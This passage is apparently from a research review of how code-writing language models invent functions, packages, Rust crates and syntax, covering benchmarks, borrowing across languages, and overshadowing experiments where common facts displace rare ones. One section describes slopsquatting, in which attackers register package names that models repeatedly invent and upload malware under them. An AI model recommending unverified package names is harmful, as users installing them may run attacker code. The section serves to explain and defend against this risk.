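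Newer work also finds that models don't always use the right function correctly even when they are shown it. In the study of Python updates described earlier, Ashik and colleagues told GPT-4o mini about a new function, `np.unique_values`, but it ignored the function and used the name for a variable. Zhang and colleagues tested models on libraries that first appeared in 2024, which the models' training data probably didn't include. When three small models used an array library called ndonnx, 26.27% of their library calls were to functions that don't exist. Giving the models exact specifications of the functions each task needed cut that to 1.58%.

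Yet many of the programs still failed because the models left out necessary functions or used functions incorrectly. On tasks for the other library, numba-cuda, even the much larger DeepSeek-V3 solved only 39.04% with the specifications, up from 29.95% without them.

One of these failures looks like transfer. The prompt gave DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B the form `where(cond, a, b)`, but the model wrote `where(y == 0)`, omitting two arguments. Zhang and colleagues think the model misread the signature. But a one-argument `where` is legal in NumPy, the standard array library for Python, so the model may have written a NumPy call with ndonnx's name in front.

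### Frequency, age and complexity

In CloudAPIBench, models call rare functions incorrectly more often than common ones. This doesn't prove that rarity causes the errors, since rare functions also differ from common ones in other ways.

One difference is age. A function that Amazon released last month appears rarely in any corpus, and it may have come out after a model's training data ended. Jain and colleagues open their paper with a recently released function as an example. They also count occurrences by name, so if two Amazon services each have a function with the same name, both functions are credited with all the occurrences, even if hardly anyone uses one of the services.

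Complexity may also explain some of the errors on rare functions. Jain and colleagues partly controlled for this by spreading the number of required arguments evenly within each frequency group, but they did not do the same for name length. If a model gets each piece of a name right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets a three-piece name right 0.95³ ≈ 86% of the time and an eight-piece name right only 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of the time. The longer name would do worse even if the corpus covered both equally well. *A Comprehensive Framework for Evaluating API-oriented Code Generation in Large Language Models* found more errors on less popular Java methods, but also on longer ones, and the correlation between popularity and length was 0.44 to 0.51.

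The best way to test whether scarce training data is the cause is to keep the library the same and change the training, as Zhang and colleagues did. They had each model write practice problems and solutions from a library's specifications, discarded the solutions that failed automatic checks, and trained the model on the rest. After about 20,000 examples for ndonnx, the three models' rate of non-existent calls fell from 26.27% to 4.32%, with no documentation in the prompt. One of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 47.99% of the tasks at the first attempt, up from 23.37%. The library's age and complexity had not changed, so they cannot explain the improvement. Nor had the models become better programmers in general, since their scores on ordinary programming tests mostly fell slightly.

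So scarcity does cause errors, at least in small models. It is harder to say how much it matters in the models of 2026. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested a system that looks up libraries and checks the code against them. GPT-5 benefited, but weaker models gained more, and library errors fell by over 40% in some of those.

However, *A Decade in a Day* (2026) found no consistent gain from giving agents access to the official documentation when they operated eight desktop applications through code. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 77.4% of tasks without the documentation and 75.5% with it. The agents were instructed to consult it when uncertain, which helps little if an agent doesn't detect its own uncertainty.

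In *AgentLTL* (2026), agents correctly answered 52.0% of questions about niche software projects but 24.0% of those about the best-known libraries. *AgentLTL* suggests that famous libraries are bigger, so the right function is harder to find. That's plausible, and it's a reason not to treat popularity as a measure of ease. An agent that can read the source code may find a small tool with six flags easier to use than a famous one with two hundred.

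Outside software, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relation between how common a medical concept was and how often models invented a code for it (a correlation of −0.04). But the paper measured how common each concept was in its own test dataset, which may be a poor guide to the models' training data.

### Rare libraries with familiar relatives

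Rarity can explain why a model lacks the right answer, but not which wrong answer it gives. `get_latest_upgrade_details` came from the wording of the request, `getReact` probably from a Java convention, and the one-argument `where` probably from NumPy. A benchmark counts all three equally as errors, so its error rate doesn't distinguish between them.

Models also do not always invent a call when they lack the documentation for it. Zhang and colleagues chose two libraries that date from 2024. Without documentation, the models invented 26.27% of their calls to ndonnx but only 8.28% of their calls to numba-cuda. The rate for numba-cuda is probably lower because the library continues code that had shipped for years inside an older package, Numba, and programs still import it as `numba.cuda`.

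Resemblance may have helped in the same way with the four less common libraries that Chen, Chen and colleagues tested. Without documentation, models solved 56.29% of the tasks for Pandas, a very popular data-analysis library, and a smaller share for each of the four. Among the four, however, success rates did not always rise with popularity. Models solved roughly 22% of the tasks for GeoPandas, which about 84,500 public code files import, but 41.39% for Ivy, which about 30,500 import. The tasks differed, and Ivy's may have been easier. Still, Ivy's developers built it to mirror PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two best-known machine-learning libraries, so a model that treats Ivy as PyTorch under another name will often be right.

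## Package names and syntax borrowed from other programming languages

A package is a bundle of code that programmers install by name. Package names are easier to trace than function names because many languages have a public registry that lists them, such as PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and crates.io for Rust. When a model recommends a Python package that isn't on PyPI, anyone can check whether npm has a package with that name. A match suggests that the model may have borrowed the name from JavaScript.

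### Python names that exist in JavaScript

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) checked on a large scale whether the packages that models name exist. They collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models, and took package names from the install commands and from the models' answers to follow-up questions about what the code needed. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of those didn't exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for the open models.

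The models invented 76,489 different package names for Python alone. Of these, 6,705 (8.7%) were real npm packages, and another 663 were in eight other registries. About nine in ten therefore matched no package in any registry that Spracklen and colleagues checked.

Even the 8.7% is hard to interpret, because npm had 5.1 million packages at the time, against PyPI's 573,000, and a plausible invented name will sometimes match an npm package by chance. Nobody measured how often this happens. The matches with R, a language for statistics, are more suggestive of confusion between languages. R's registry is far smaller than npm, yet it had 293 matches, more than any language except JavaScript. Python and R programmers do much of the same work, so a model could easily mix up their packages.

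Outdated information explains very few of the invented package names. Only 133 had once been on PyPI and had since disappeared, so few are like `headscale routes`, a command that used to be correct.

### Invented crates in Rust

*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports a much higher share of borrowed names. Rust is a language for fast, low-level software, and its programmers call packages crates. Six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, each wrote code for 2,794 tasks drawn from Stack Overflow questions, documented functions in GitHub projects, and descriptions of popular crates. Software extracted 48,494 references to crates from the code and found no match for 10,779 of them (22.23%) in a list of known crates.

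Zheng and colleagues examined the invented names that came up more than ten times, leaving out those of standard-library modules (parts of the code that comes with Rust). They found that 38.9% of these names clearly appeared in another language's ecosystem or on a platform such as Windows or Android.

By the study's count, 45.47% of all the hallucinations were real standard-library modules that the model had treated as separate crates. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this error comes from Python. Python uses the same syntax to load a standard module (`import json`) and an installed package (`import requests`). In Rust, the `thread` module belongs to the crate `std`, so a programmer must write `std::thread` in full or declare `use std::thread;` first. A model that follows Python's pattern might leave out the `std`.

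That explanation fits only some of the errors. The study's main example is code that calls `HashMap::new` without a `use` line, and forgetting an import causes an error in Python too.

Model size made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-Coder invented 20.41% of its crates with 0.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and 20.07% with 32 billion. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token, also had little effect. As it rose from 0 to 5, the larger Qwen model's rate stayed between 20.65% and 21.10%. In the Python tests by Spracklen and colleagues, however, open models at the highest temperatures named more nonexistent packages than real ones.

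Zheng and colleagues think the cause may be a shortage of Rust in the training data. If so, a larger model has little more Rust to learn from, and changing how it picks tokens can't supply the missing facts.

### Correct Rust counted as an invention

A simpler explanation is that the study may have counted correct code as hallucinations. One of its extraction rules treats the name before a double colon, as in `tokio::spawn`, as a crate, but in correct Rust that name often isn't one. After `use std::thread;`, a program can call `thread::spawn`, and after `use std::time::Duration;`, it can write `Duration::from_secs(5)`. The paper describes no step that checks for the earlier `use` line. Without one, the software would record `thread` and `duration` as crates, find neither on its list, and count two hallucinations in a correct program. The names `thread` and `duration` are the two most frequent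 entries in the study, with 1,086 and 828 occurrences.

Five of the ten most frequent entries look stranger. Two of them, `trefcell` and `thashset`, are the ordinary Rust types `RefCell` and `HashSet` in lower case with a `t` added to the front, and the other three follow the same pattern. The most likely cause, though this is an inference, is the tab character that programmers use to indent code, which text formats often store as a backslash followed by a `t`. If the extractor dropped the backslash and kept the letter, an indented line beginning with `RefCell::new` would produce `trefcell`. The five entries add up to 1,348 occurrences, and probably no model wrote any of them.

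Another listed invention is "my" followed by the name of a Rust construct, which is how people name a type in a throwaway example. The extractor apparently counted types that the program defined. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their parser may mistake other identifiers for crates, but they don't estimate how often.

If much of the count is correct code, we would expect model size and temperature to have no effect, since any model that can write Rust will use `thread::spawn`. That would also explain why the tiny Qwen model, at 20.41%, did better than Claude 4 Opus, at 26.90%, which is hard to believe if the test measures knowledge of which crates exist.

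In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) avoided the extraction problem by asking models for a plain list of packages. Their results for Rust look quite different.

| Study | Model family | Smaller model: invented crates | Larger model: invented crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 18.46% (16B) | 21.92% (236B) |
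| Zheng and colleagues | OpenCoder | 19.54% (1.5B) | 19.28% (8B) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.41% (0.5B) | 20.07% (32B) |
| Djire and colleagues | DeepSeek-Coder | 49.1% (1.3B) | 44.8% (6.7B) |
| Djire and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 39.9% (1B) | 18.5% (4B) |
| Djire and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 | 63.1% (1.5B) | 33.7% (3B) |

The two studies' findings on remedies also differ. Zheng and colleagues added the names and descriptions of five relevant crates to the prompt, along with a short list of standard-library modules. Of the three models tested this way, two improved by less than two percentage points and one got slightly worse. Asking the models to check their own crate names and write standard-library paths in full helped slightly more, with gains of 2.2 to 3.3 points.

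Djire and colleagues found that retrieval cut the rate of invented Rust crates by 24.9 points on average, but raised the rate of invented JavaScript packages by 12.7 points. All their tasks came from descriptions of popular packages, which probably made the right one easy to find. They tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show what GPT-5 would do.

The same doubts apply to the 38.9%. Zheng and colleagues give `winuser`, from the Windows programming interface, and a query parser from Python as examples of names from elsewhere. But `winuser` is also a module in `winapi`, a real Rust crate for calling Windows functions, and the Rust search library tantivy has a type called `QueryParser`. Either name could appear before a double colon in a correct Rust program.

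Even a name that is foreign to Rust may not have come from the ecosystem where it is found, because developers working in different languages often choose the same obvious word. The study doesn't report what share of real crate names also appear in other ecosystems. If that share were also about 38.9%, the figure would not be evidence of borrowing.

### Names that five models share

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the prompts from the 2024 study to five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. This produced 199,840 answers in Python and JavaScript. Churilov then checked the suspect names against the live registries in two rounds, and compared the date each existing package appeared with the date of the model's answer.

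Churilov also removed valid import names, which can differ from package names in Python. For example, the package `scikit-learn` is imported as `sklearn`. This step removed 144 to 207 supposed hallucinations per model.

After these corrections, the share of hallucinated package mentions ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. These rates are close to those of commercial models in 2024, and DeepSeek, the one open model in the group, no longer has a higher rate than the commercial models. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the prompts had been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

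Together, the five models invented 2,282 different package names, and 104 of those came from all five. In 2024, by contrast, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Random error is unlikely to explain why models from four companies invent the same name. Churilov proposes two causes.

One explanation for different models giving the same wrong package name is that they share training text. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, and the companies that train models collect much the same public pages. Each model then learns the informal name as the name to install. In that case the model is repeating what people write, not transferring something from another tool.

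The other cause is a naming convention stretched too far, which is closer to the transfer of flags. On npm, an organisation can publish packages under its own prefix, called a scope. Programs built with Ember, a framework for web applications, import code from `@ember/service`, which looks exactly like a package in Ember's scope. But Ember ships that module inside its main package, so there is no `@ember/service` to install. Four of the 104 names are of this kind. (Some of their 148 mentions may have been correct, since Churilov removed valid import names only for Python.)

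Names that only some of the five models produced show the same thing. Claude Haiku 4.5 used a real package for sending monitoring data, `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http`. In the same program it used `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which doesn't exist but follows the same pattern of "exporter", then the kind of data, then the destination. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the command-line tool `sql2dbml` and linked to a package called `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`. The command is real, but it comes with the package `@dbml/cli`. The model apparently inferred the package's name from the command's.

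Churilov tested neither cause. Another possible cause is the wording of the prompts, which were the same for all five models. In CloudAPIBench, a model built `get_latest_upgrade_details` from the words of the request, and five models could easily build a package name the same way.

Some of the shared names may also be misspellings, since 54 of the 104 are one character away from a registered package. That test is weaker than it sounds because the two registries now hold about five million names. Churilov rejected a two-character limit as uninformative because 81 of the 104 names would match a registered package. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that 86.48% of the invented crate names in their study were within five characters of a real one. Crates.io is smaller, but five characters is a very generous limit for names this short.

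All five models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, the reverse of the 2024 result. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 5.13% of the packages it mentioned in Python and 1.67% in JavaScript. Churilov suggests that models have more ways to form a plausible wrong name in Python because its naming is less uniform, with underscores, hyphens and dots all in use and package names that differ from module names.

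### When someone registers an invented package

An invented rclone flag will probably keep producing an error, because only rclone's developers decide which flags it accepts. But almost anyone can add a package to PyPI or npm. If an attacker notices that a model keeps recommending a package that doesn't exist, they can register the name and upload malicious code under it. The next user who follows the model's advice and runs `pip install` will get that code instead of an error. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

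The attack depends on the model repeating the same invented package name, which models often do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of cases and in none of them for 39%.

Rust programmers have some protection, because mentioning a crate in the code downloads nothing. They must also list it in a separate file, `Cargo.toml`.

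So far, attackers seem to have used few of these names. Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 had been registered within about six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names, which stayed online for those six months. Published and unpublished names were registered at about the same rate, roughly 1%, though the comparison could have detected only a large difference. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malicious packages, which the registries had since taken down.

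Looking a name up in the registry is therefore a weaker check than looking a flag up in the manual, because it fails when an attacker has already registered the invented name. Spracklen and colleagues tried to prevent such inventions by retraining a DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages. Its rate of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but its score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

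### Syntax from a neighbouring language

Borrowed syntax is sometimes easier to trace, because the language it came from is in the prompt. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python functions into WhyML, a niche language for writing programs that a computer can prove correct. A checker called Why3 tested each translation, and the model had up to ten attempts to fix the errors.

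In a binary search function written in WhyML, the model used Python's division operator, `/`. WhyML divides whole numbers with a function called `div`, and the checker rejected `/` as an unknown symbol. After this and several other errors, the model needed eight attempts to write a version that the checker accepted.

Python is the obvious source of the division operator, but C, Java and OCaml use the same one, and WhyML looks a lot like OCaml. Danial and Khan attribute about half of the errors to gaps in the model's knowledge, which led it to call Why3 libraries that don't exist, for example. They attribute about 30% to syntax of any kind, borrowed or not. These shares are rough because they come from only ten functions and one model.

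Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TIT*, went further and took the neighbouring language out of the prompt. They first measured how many compilation errors in translated programs came from leftovers of the original language. The share ranged from 4.08% to 32.69% across the language models they tested. (This includes cases in which the model ignored the request and simply continued the original program.)

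They then replaced the original program with an outline of its structure, without language-specific details such as the colon that opens a block in Python, and trained three models to translate from the outline. Leftovers from the source language fell by 72.73%, 17.65% and 80.00%. The extra training may account for part of the improvement, but the result suggests that the source language in the prompt was causing errors. None of the package studies includes a test like this.

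Models also borrow from other programming languages when the prompt contains none of them. Moumoula, Kabore and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Programming Language Confusion*, found that models asked for code in one language tend to drift into Python or a language with similar syntax. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (2025) quotes researchers who watched models write Hazel, a little-known functional language, with syntax and library functions from OCaml and Elm. This is stronger evidence of borrowing than a matching package name, because a model is much less likely to produce another language's syntax by chance than to produce a single matching word.

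Some of this borrowing gives the right answer. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, tested four models on Gleam and MoonBit, languages so new that the models had probably seen very little of either. One task was to compute a cube's volume in MoonBit. The prompt supplied the function's first line, which looks like Rust, and the answer, `return l * l * l;`, is also valid in Java.

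On a set of mostly simple programming tasks, GPT-4o solved 20.31% in Gleam and 16.54% in MoonBit. On hard tasks, it solved less than 1% in either language. Syntax errors caused about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures and up to 90% of o3-mini's. Giagnorio and colleagues didn't record which language the wrong syntax resembled, so the models may have invented some of it rather than borrowed it from another language.

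Results for two better-known languages, Lua and R, suggest that models benefit when a language resembles Python. Lua looks more like Python than R does, and the models scored higher in Lua in 11 of 12 comparisons, even though R has nearly twice as many public repositories on GitHub.

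## Training experiments in which a common fact displaces a rare one

When a model writes a package name that exists in another programming language, it may have borrowed the name from that language, but the match doesn't prove it. To show that common text makes a model get a rare fact wrong, researchers have to control its training data. Several groups have done this by training models on invented facts in chosen proportions. None of them used command-line flags, so the conclusions about flags below are extrapolations.

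### Pooling the evidence from similar tools

A small calculation shows how a model could have read the truth about a tool and still get it wrong. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the question is whether a little-known tool keeps extra files at the destination unless the user adds a flag. Similar tools supply general evidence worth 20 documents, and 95% of it (19 documents' worth) shows that behaviour. Two documents about the tool itself show that it deletes the files. Adding everything up gives

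confidence that the tool keeps extra files = 19 / (20 + 2) ≈ 86%

Both documents about the tool support the right answer, but confidence in it is only 14%. With 18 documents about the tool, confidence in the two answers is equal. With 200, confidence in the wrong answer falls to 19/220, or about 9%.

On average, pooling like this works well. If 95 of 100 little-known tools follow the convention, someone who always assumes it will be right about 95 of them without reading about any. Pooling also gives some protection against a bad document, such as an outdated Headscale guide. But it gets the other five tools wrong, and the confidence levels give little warning of this. With two documents on each tool, confidence in the convention is 86% for a tool that breaks it and 95% for one that follows it.

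A careful reader would give two documents about a tool much more weight than two about its relatives, rather than adding up documents in this way, because the tool either keeps extra files or deletes them. Someone who began 95% sure that the tool followed the convention, and thought each document had a 90% chance of being right, would be only 19% sure after two independent documents contradicted it. The experiments below test whether models behave more like this reader or more like the crude sum.

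### Shared and distinguishing words

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, describe a model that completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un. The words "North Korea" had outweighed "singer". They call this overshadowing. (The paper is separate from the ndonnx study, whose first author is also called Zhang.)

To measure it, they use two sets of facts that share most of their wording. The common set has *m* statements, all with the same answer, and the rare set has *n* statements with a different answer. Only the distinguishing words tell a model which answer is right. Overshadowing occurs when the model receives a rare question and gives the common answer. The measures are

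RR = probability of the common answer to a common question

HR = probability of the common answer to a rare question

R = HR / RR

The relative hallucination rate, R, is how often a model gives the common answer to rare questions divided by how often it gives that answer to common questions (RR). Dividing by RR allows for common facts that the model never learned properly. If a model gives the common answer to 72% of rare questions and 90% of common ones, R is 80%. When R is 100%, the model gives the common answer equally often to both, as if the distinguishing words weren't there.

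Two ratios describe the training data. The popularity ratio is P = *m*/*n*. The length ratio L is the number of tokens in the whole question divided by the number of distinguishing tokens. In the North Korea example, six tokens are shared and one is distinguishing, so L = 7. With S for the number of parameters in the model, Zhang and colleagues' log-linear law is

R = α log(P / P_c)

R = β log(L / L_c)

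R = γ log(S / S_c)

Each line describes what happens when one quantity changes and the other two stay fixed. The Greek letters and the values marked *c* are constants fitted to the results. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises R as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. (The lines have to flatten somewhere, since a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time.)

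The question "How do I make rclone delete files from the destination that are gone from the source?" shows how the terms apply.

| Term | In the rclone question |
|---|---|
| Shared wording | Everything except the program's name |
| Distinguishing wording | `rclone` |
| Common answer | Add `--delete` |
| Rare answer | Use `rclone sync`, which deletes them without a flag |
| P | Texts that pair this wording with `--delete`, divided by texts that give rclone's behaviour |
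| L | 16, if each word is one token |
| R | How often the model answers `--delete` for rclone, relative to how often it does so for rsync |

If the user types only "rclone delete flag?", L is 3. According to the law, describing the task at length makes the borrowed answer more likely, even though a full description is otherwise good practice.

P is a ratio, so a fact can be displaced without being rare in absolute terms. A tool with 1,000 documents against a rival's 100,000 has the same P as a tool with 10 against 1,000. Competition is therefore a different cause from scarcity, which CloudAPIBench measured, though both usually affect a niche tool.

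### Models trained on random tokens

Because nobody can count every way a real corpus expresses a fact, Zhang and colleagues built statements from random tokens, which let them set P and L exactly. They trained ten models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, to predict the next token in these statements. They varied P from 2:1 to 100:1 and L from 1:1 to 100:1, each time holding the other ratio at 5:1. R rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of P, of L and of model size.

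Each common statement had its own distinguishing tokens, but all of them led to the same answer. At 100:1, the training data therefore contained a hundred different cases that followed a pattern for each one that broke it. This is like the pooling calculation, where many tools share a convention and one departs from it. It is less like rsync, where one name appears in a huge number of documents, and the experiment doesn't show whether repeating a single name has the same effect.

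An earlier paper by the same group gives the rates in detail. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, report these values of R on random-token data:

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
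| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 76.6% | 85.2% | 95.1% | 98.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.5% | 86.2% | 96.3% | 100.0% |

The effect of popularity is large and consistent. The training data contained the right answer to every rare question, but at 100:1 the models gave the common answer to rare questions almost as often as to common ones. In this setting they behaved much more like the crude sum than the careful reader.

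Model size has a much weaker effect. The Pythia models share a design, so they give the fairest comparison. Averaged over the four ratios, R was 77.3% for the smallest model, near 78% for the three sizes in between, and 82.1% for the largest. At 100:1, the smallest did worse than the largest. Most of the apparent size effect comes from comparing Pythia with GPT-J and Llama, which differ from it in other ways.

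The 2025 paper is also unclear about its method. It describes training every model from scratch, but its appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama 2 on the synthetic data, which would mean further training a model that had already been trained. It gives the dataset's size as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another. Both figures are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens in a real training corpus.

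Zhang and colleagues think overshadowing is generalisation taken too far, and one of their 2024 experiments supports this. They varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small and pushes it towards general patterns over memorised details. Stronger weight decay raised both their measure of generalisation and the hallucination rate.

Their mathematical argument shows that an upper limit on a model's error for the common facts falls as *m* grows. This matches the trend but doesn't establish anything about errors on the rare facts.

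### Invented events and finished models

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a law fitted to random tokens could predict errors in ordinary English. They fine-tuned models on invented facts about times, locations, gender and other subjects. In one location example, the answer was "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. Overshadowing occurred when the model answered "Dubai" for the sixth.

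The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, so for a true rate of 50% they were typically about four points off. Nobody has fitted the law to software, and the constants may not carry over to flags, because the rate seems to depend a good deal on the kind of fact. In the 2024 experiments, the rate for Llama 2 at 10:1 was 45.7% on questions about dates and 72.7% on questions containing "not".

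Zhang and colleagues also looked for overshadowing in OLMo-7B, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, anyone can search. When they asked the model for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in Dolma and none of female ones. This is an imperfect example of overshadowing, because a count of zero means there was no rare fact to displace.

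A better example is Zhang and colleagues' question about who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, to which OLMo answered Albert Einstein. The corpus had 11,365 relevant mentions without a negation and 7,265 with one, a ratio of only about 1.6:1. They show a few such prompts, which they chose to display the problem, and don't report how often OLMo made this kind of mistake.

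GPT-4o's training data is secret, so the researchers could vary only the length of the question. They asked how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when someone opened it, and the model correctly answered 0%. When they described the box and its contents at greater length, still stating that the cat was dead, the model answered 50%, as in the famous thought experiment. A single pair of prompts is weak evidence, but the result is what the law predicts when L increases.

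### Overshadowing during longer training

*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar random-token experiment on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. R, measured after every pass through the data, often climbed to nearly 100% early on and eventually fell to 0%. The models learned the pattern, applied it to everything, and then learned the exceptions.

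Huang and colleagues attribute this to how the error is divided between common statements and exceptions at each stage of training. With 100 common statements for each exception, an exception accounts for about 1% of the error at the start, so nearly every change to the model helps it learn the pattern. Once the model knows the pattern, the common statements contribute very little error. The exceptions then make up much of what is left, so the model starts to learn them.

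In these runs, a higher P made overshadowing begin and end sooner. It ended sooner because the amount of data was fixed, so a higher P meant fewer exceptions to learn. With more data, overshadowing ended later because there were more exceptions.

The log-linear law may therefore describe models at one stage of training. Zhang and colleagues report training their models until they converged, so the two papers disagree about the final result of training. Their experiments differ in their data and possibly in when training stopped.

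A real model may never reach the recovery stage for a rare flag. Developers usually train a model on most of its corpus only once or a few times, so a flag that appears in two documents might come up only a handful of times during training. Huang and colleagues also attribute overshadowing in finished models to insufficient training on the rare facts. The ndonnx experiment described earlier, in which extra training reduced invented calls, is consistent with this.

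They also examined the models' attention heads, which draw information from particular earlier tokens. As R fell, some heads began to focus strongly on the distinguishing token. When overshadowing got worse, some of those heads lost that focus.

### Larger models and rare facts

The claim that larger models overshadow more is the hardest part of the law to accept. In CloudAPIBench, larger models wrote more valid calls to rare functions. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found the same direction in a broader test. They asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, the best-fitting formula was

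quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀(parameters) + 0.46 log₁₀(works on the topic) − 5.19)

where σ converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. On this formula, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as giving the topic 1,600 times as much literature. Larger models also recalled less famous papers. Among the correct references from Llama 3.1, the median paper had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the one with 405 billion.

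The gap between topics remained even in the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. The formula also leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, and references are only one kind of fact.

A larger model could make fewer mistakes and still overshadow more. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a small model answers 20% of rare questions correctly, gives the common answer to 30% and writes nonsense for the other 50%. A larger one answers 50% correctly, gives the common answer to 40% and writes nonsense for 10%. The larger model gives the common answer more often, and most of its mistakes are real flags from another tool. But this can't explain values of R near 100%, which leave hardly any room for correct answers.

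Huang and colleagues' results offer a better explanation. Their larger models began to show overshadowing sooner and recovered from it faster, so the smaller model looks better early in training and the larger one looks better later. Current models are far larger than any in these experiments and are trained for far longer, so the size part of the law is a poor basis for predicting their errors.

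Among small models, greater size doesn't help with every misleading pattern. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, each written in 50 different ways. They made surnames predict facts such as birthplace, and varied how reliably they did so. The more reliable the surnames were, the worse the models did on questions about people in the training data. Performance fell as much in models with a billion parameters as in those with 100 million.

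In that experiment the surname was misleading, though it should help identify a person. A program's name could have the same effect. Even a model that attends closely to the name might attribute rsync's behaviour to a new tool with "sync" in its name.

The errors were also confident, which is a problem for the confidence rule that Jain and colleagues tested on cloud functions. Wang and colleagues found that several error-detection methods, including ones based on the model's probabilities, became much less effective as the surname pattern grew stronger.

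Finished models, including GPT-5, showed a similar pattern. The more often the subject of a question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more confident the model was in that answer, even when it was wrong, and the more likely it was to repeat it over ten attempts.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a simplified kind of learning system, if it generalises well, will pick up strong correlations of this sort and apply them confidently to cases it hasn't seen. A system that only memorises its examples avoids the problem, but it can't answer anything new. It would be unable to make the many correct guesses about a new command-line tool that come from shared conventions.

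### Interference between similar facts

A model can replace a fact with a similar one even when neither is rare. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model writing citations mixed up the details of highly cited papers with similar titles and authors. By the same reasoning, a model could confuse `diff` and `git diff` even though both have plenty of documentation.

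Models may also make more errors on questions that have many close neighbours. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, sorted general-knowledge questions by how many close neighbours each had. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 100% of the questions with fewer than 50 neighbours and 11.3% of those with more than 1,000. A perfect score from such a small model is suspicious, and may come from a group with very few questions. Questions with many neighbours may also be about more obscure subjects, so the comparison doesn't show that the neighbours caused the errors.

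In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) searched for the words in a prompt that trigger a particular wrong answer. They kept the suspected words, replaced the rest in several ways, and checked whether the same error came back. When they kept half the prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated its hallucinations about code packages 47.5% of the time. Many of these errors evidently depended on only part of the prompt.

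One of their examples resembles a question about an unfamiliar tool. They asked GPT-4o to summarise the paper at a given web address, and it described a different one, the famous paper that introduced the Adam training method. It still described the Adam paper when they replaced nearly everything except parts of the address. Familiar parts of the address pointed to the better-known paper, even though the address as a whole should have identified the right one.

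Sun and colleagues could compare such triggers with OLMo's training corpus. The more often documents containing a trigger also contained the wrong answer, the more reliably the trigger reproduced the error (correlation 0.72).

Familiar meanings also interfere when the prompt gives a new one. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), researchers redefined common words for models from four open families. The more strongly a model ordinarily preferred the familiar meaning, the more that meaning interfered, even after controlling for how common the word was. Sometimes the model gave the requested answer but still assigned extra probability to the familiar one. A model that has just read rclone's definition of `-i` has to make the same kind of switch from a familiar meaning to one that applies only in that context.

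### CoDA and the words a model underuses

If a model has learned a rare fact but produces a common one instead, changing how software picks the next token might recover the rare fact. Zhang and colleagues' method for this, CoDA ("Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge"), needs no further training.

CoDA first removes words from the prompt, one at a time, and compares the model's probabilities with and without each word. If the answers the model favours hardly depend on a word, or fit the prompt even better without it, the model may be neglecting that word. CoDA then scores each plausible next token by

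score = log(probability with the word) − log(probability without it)

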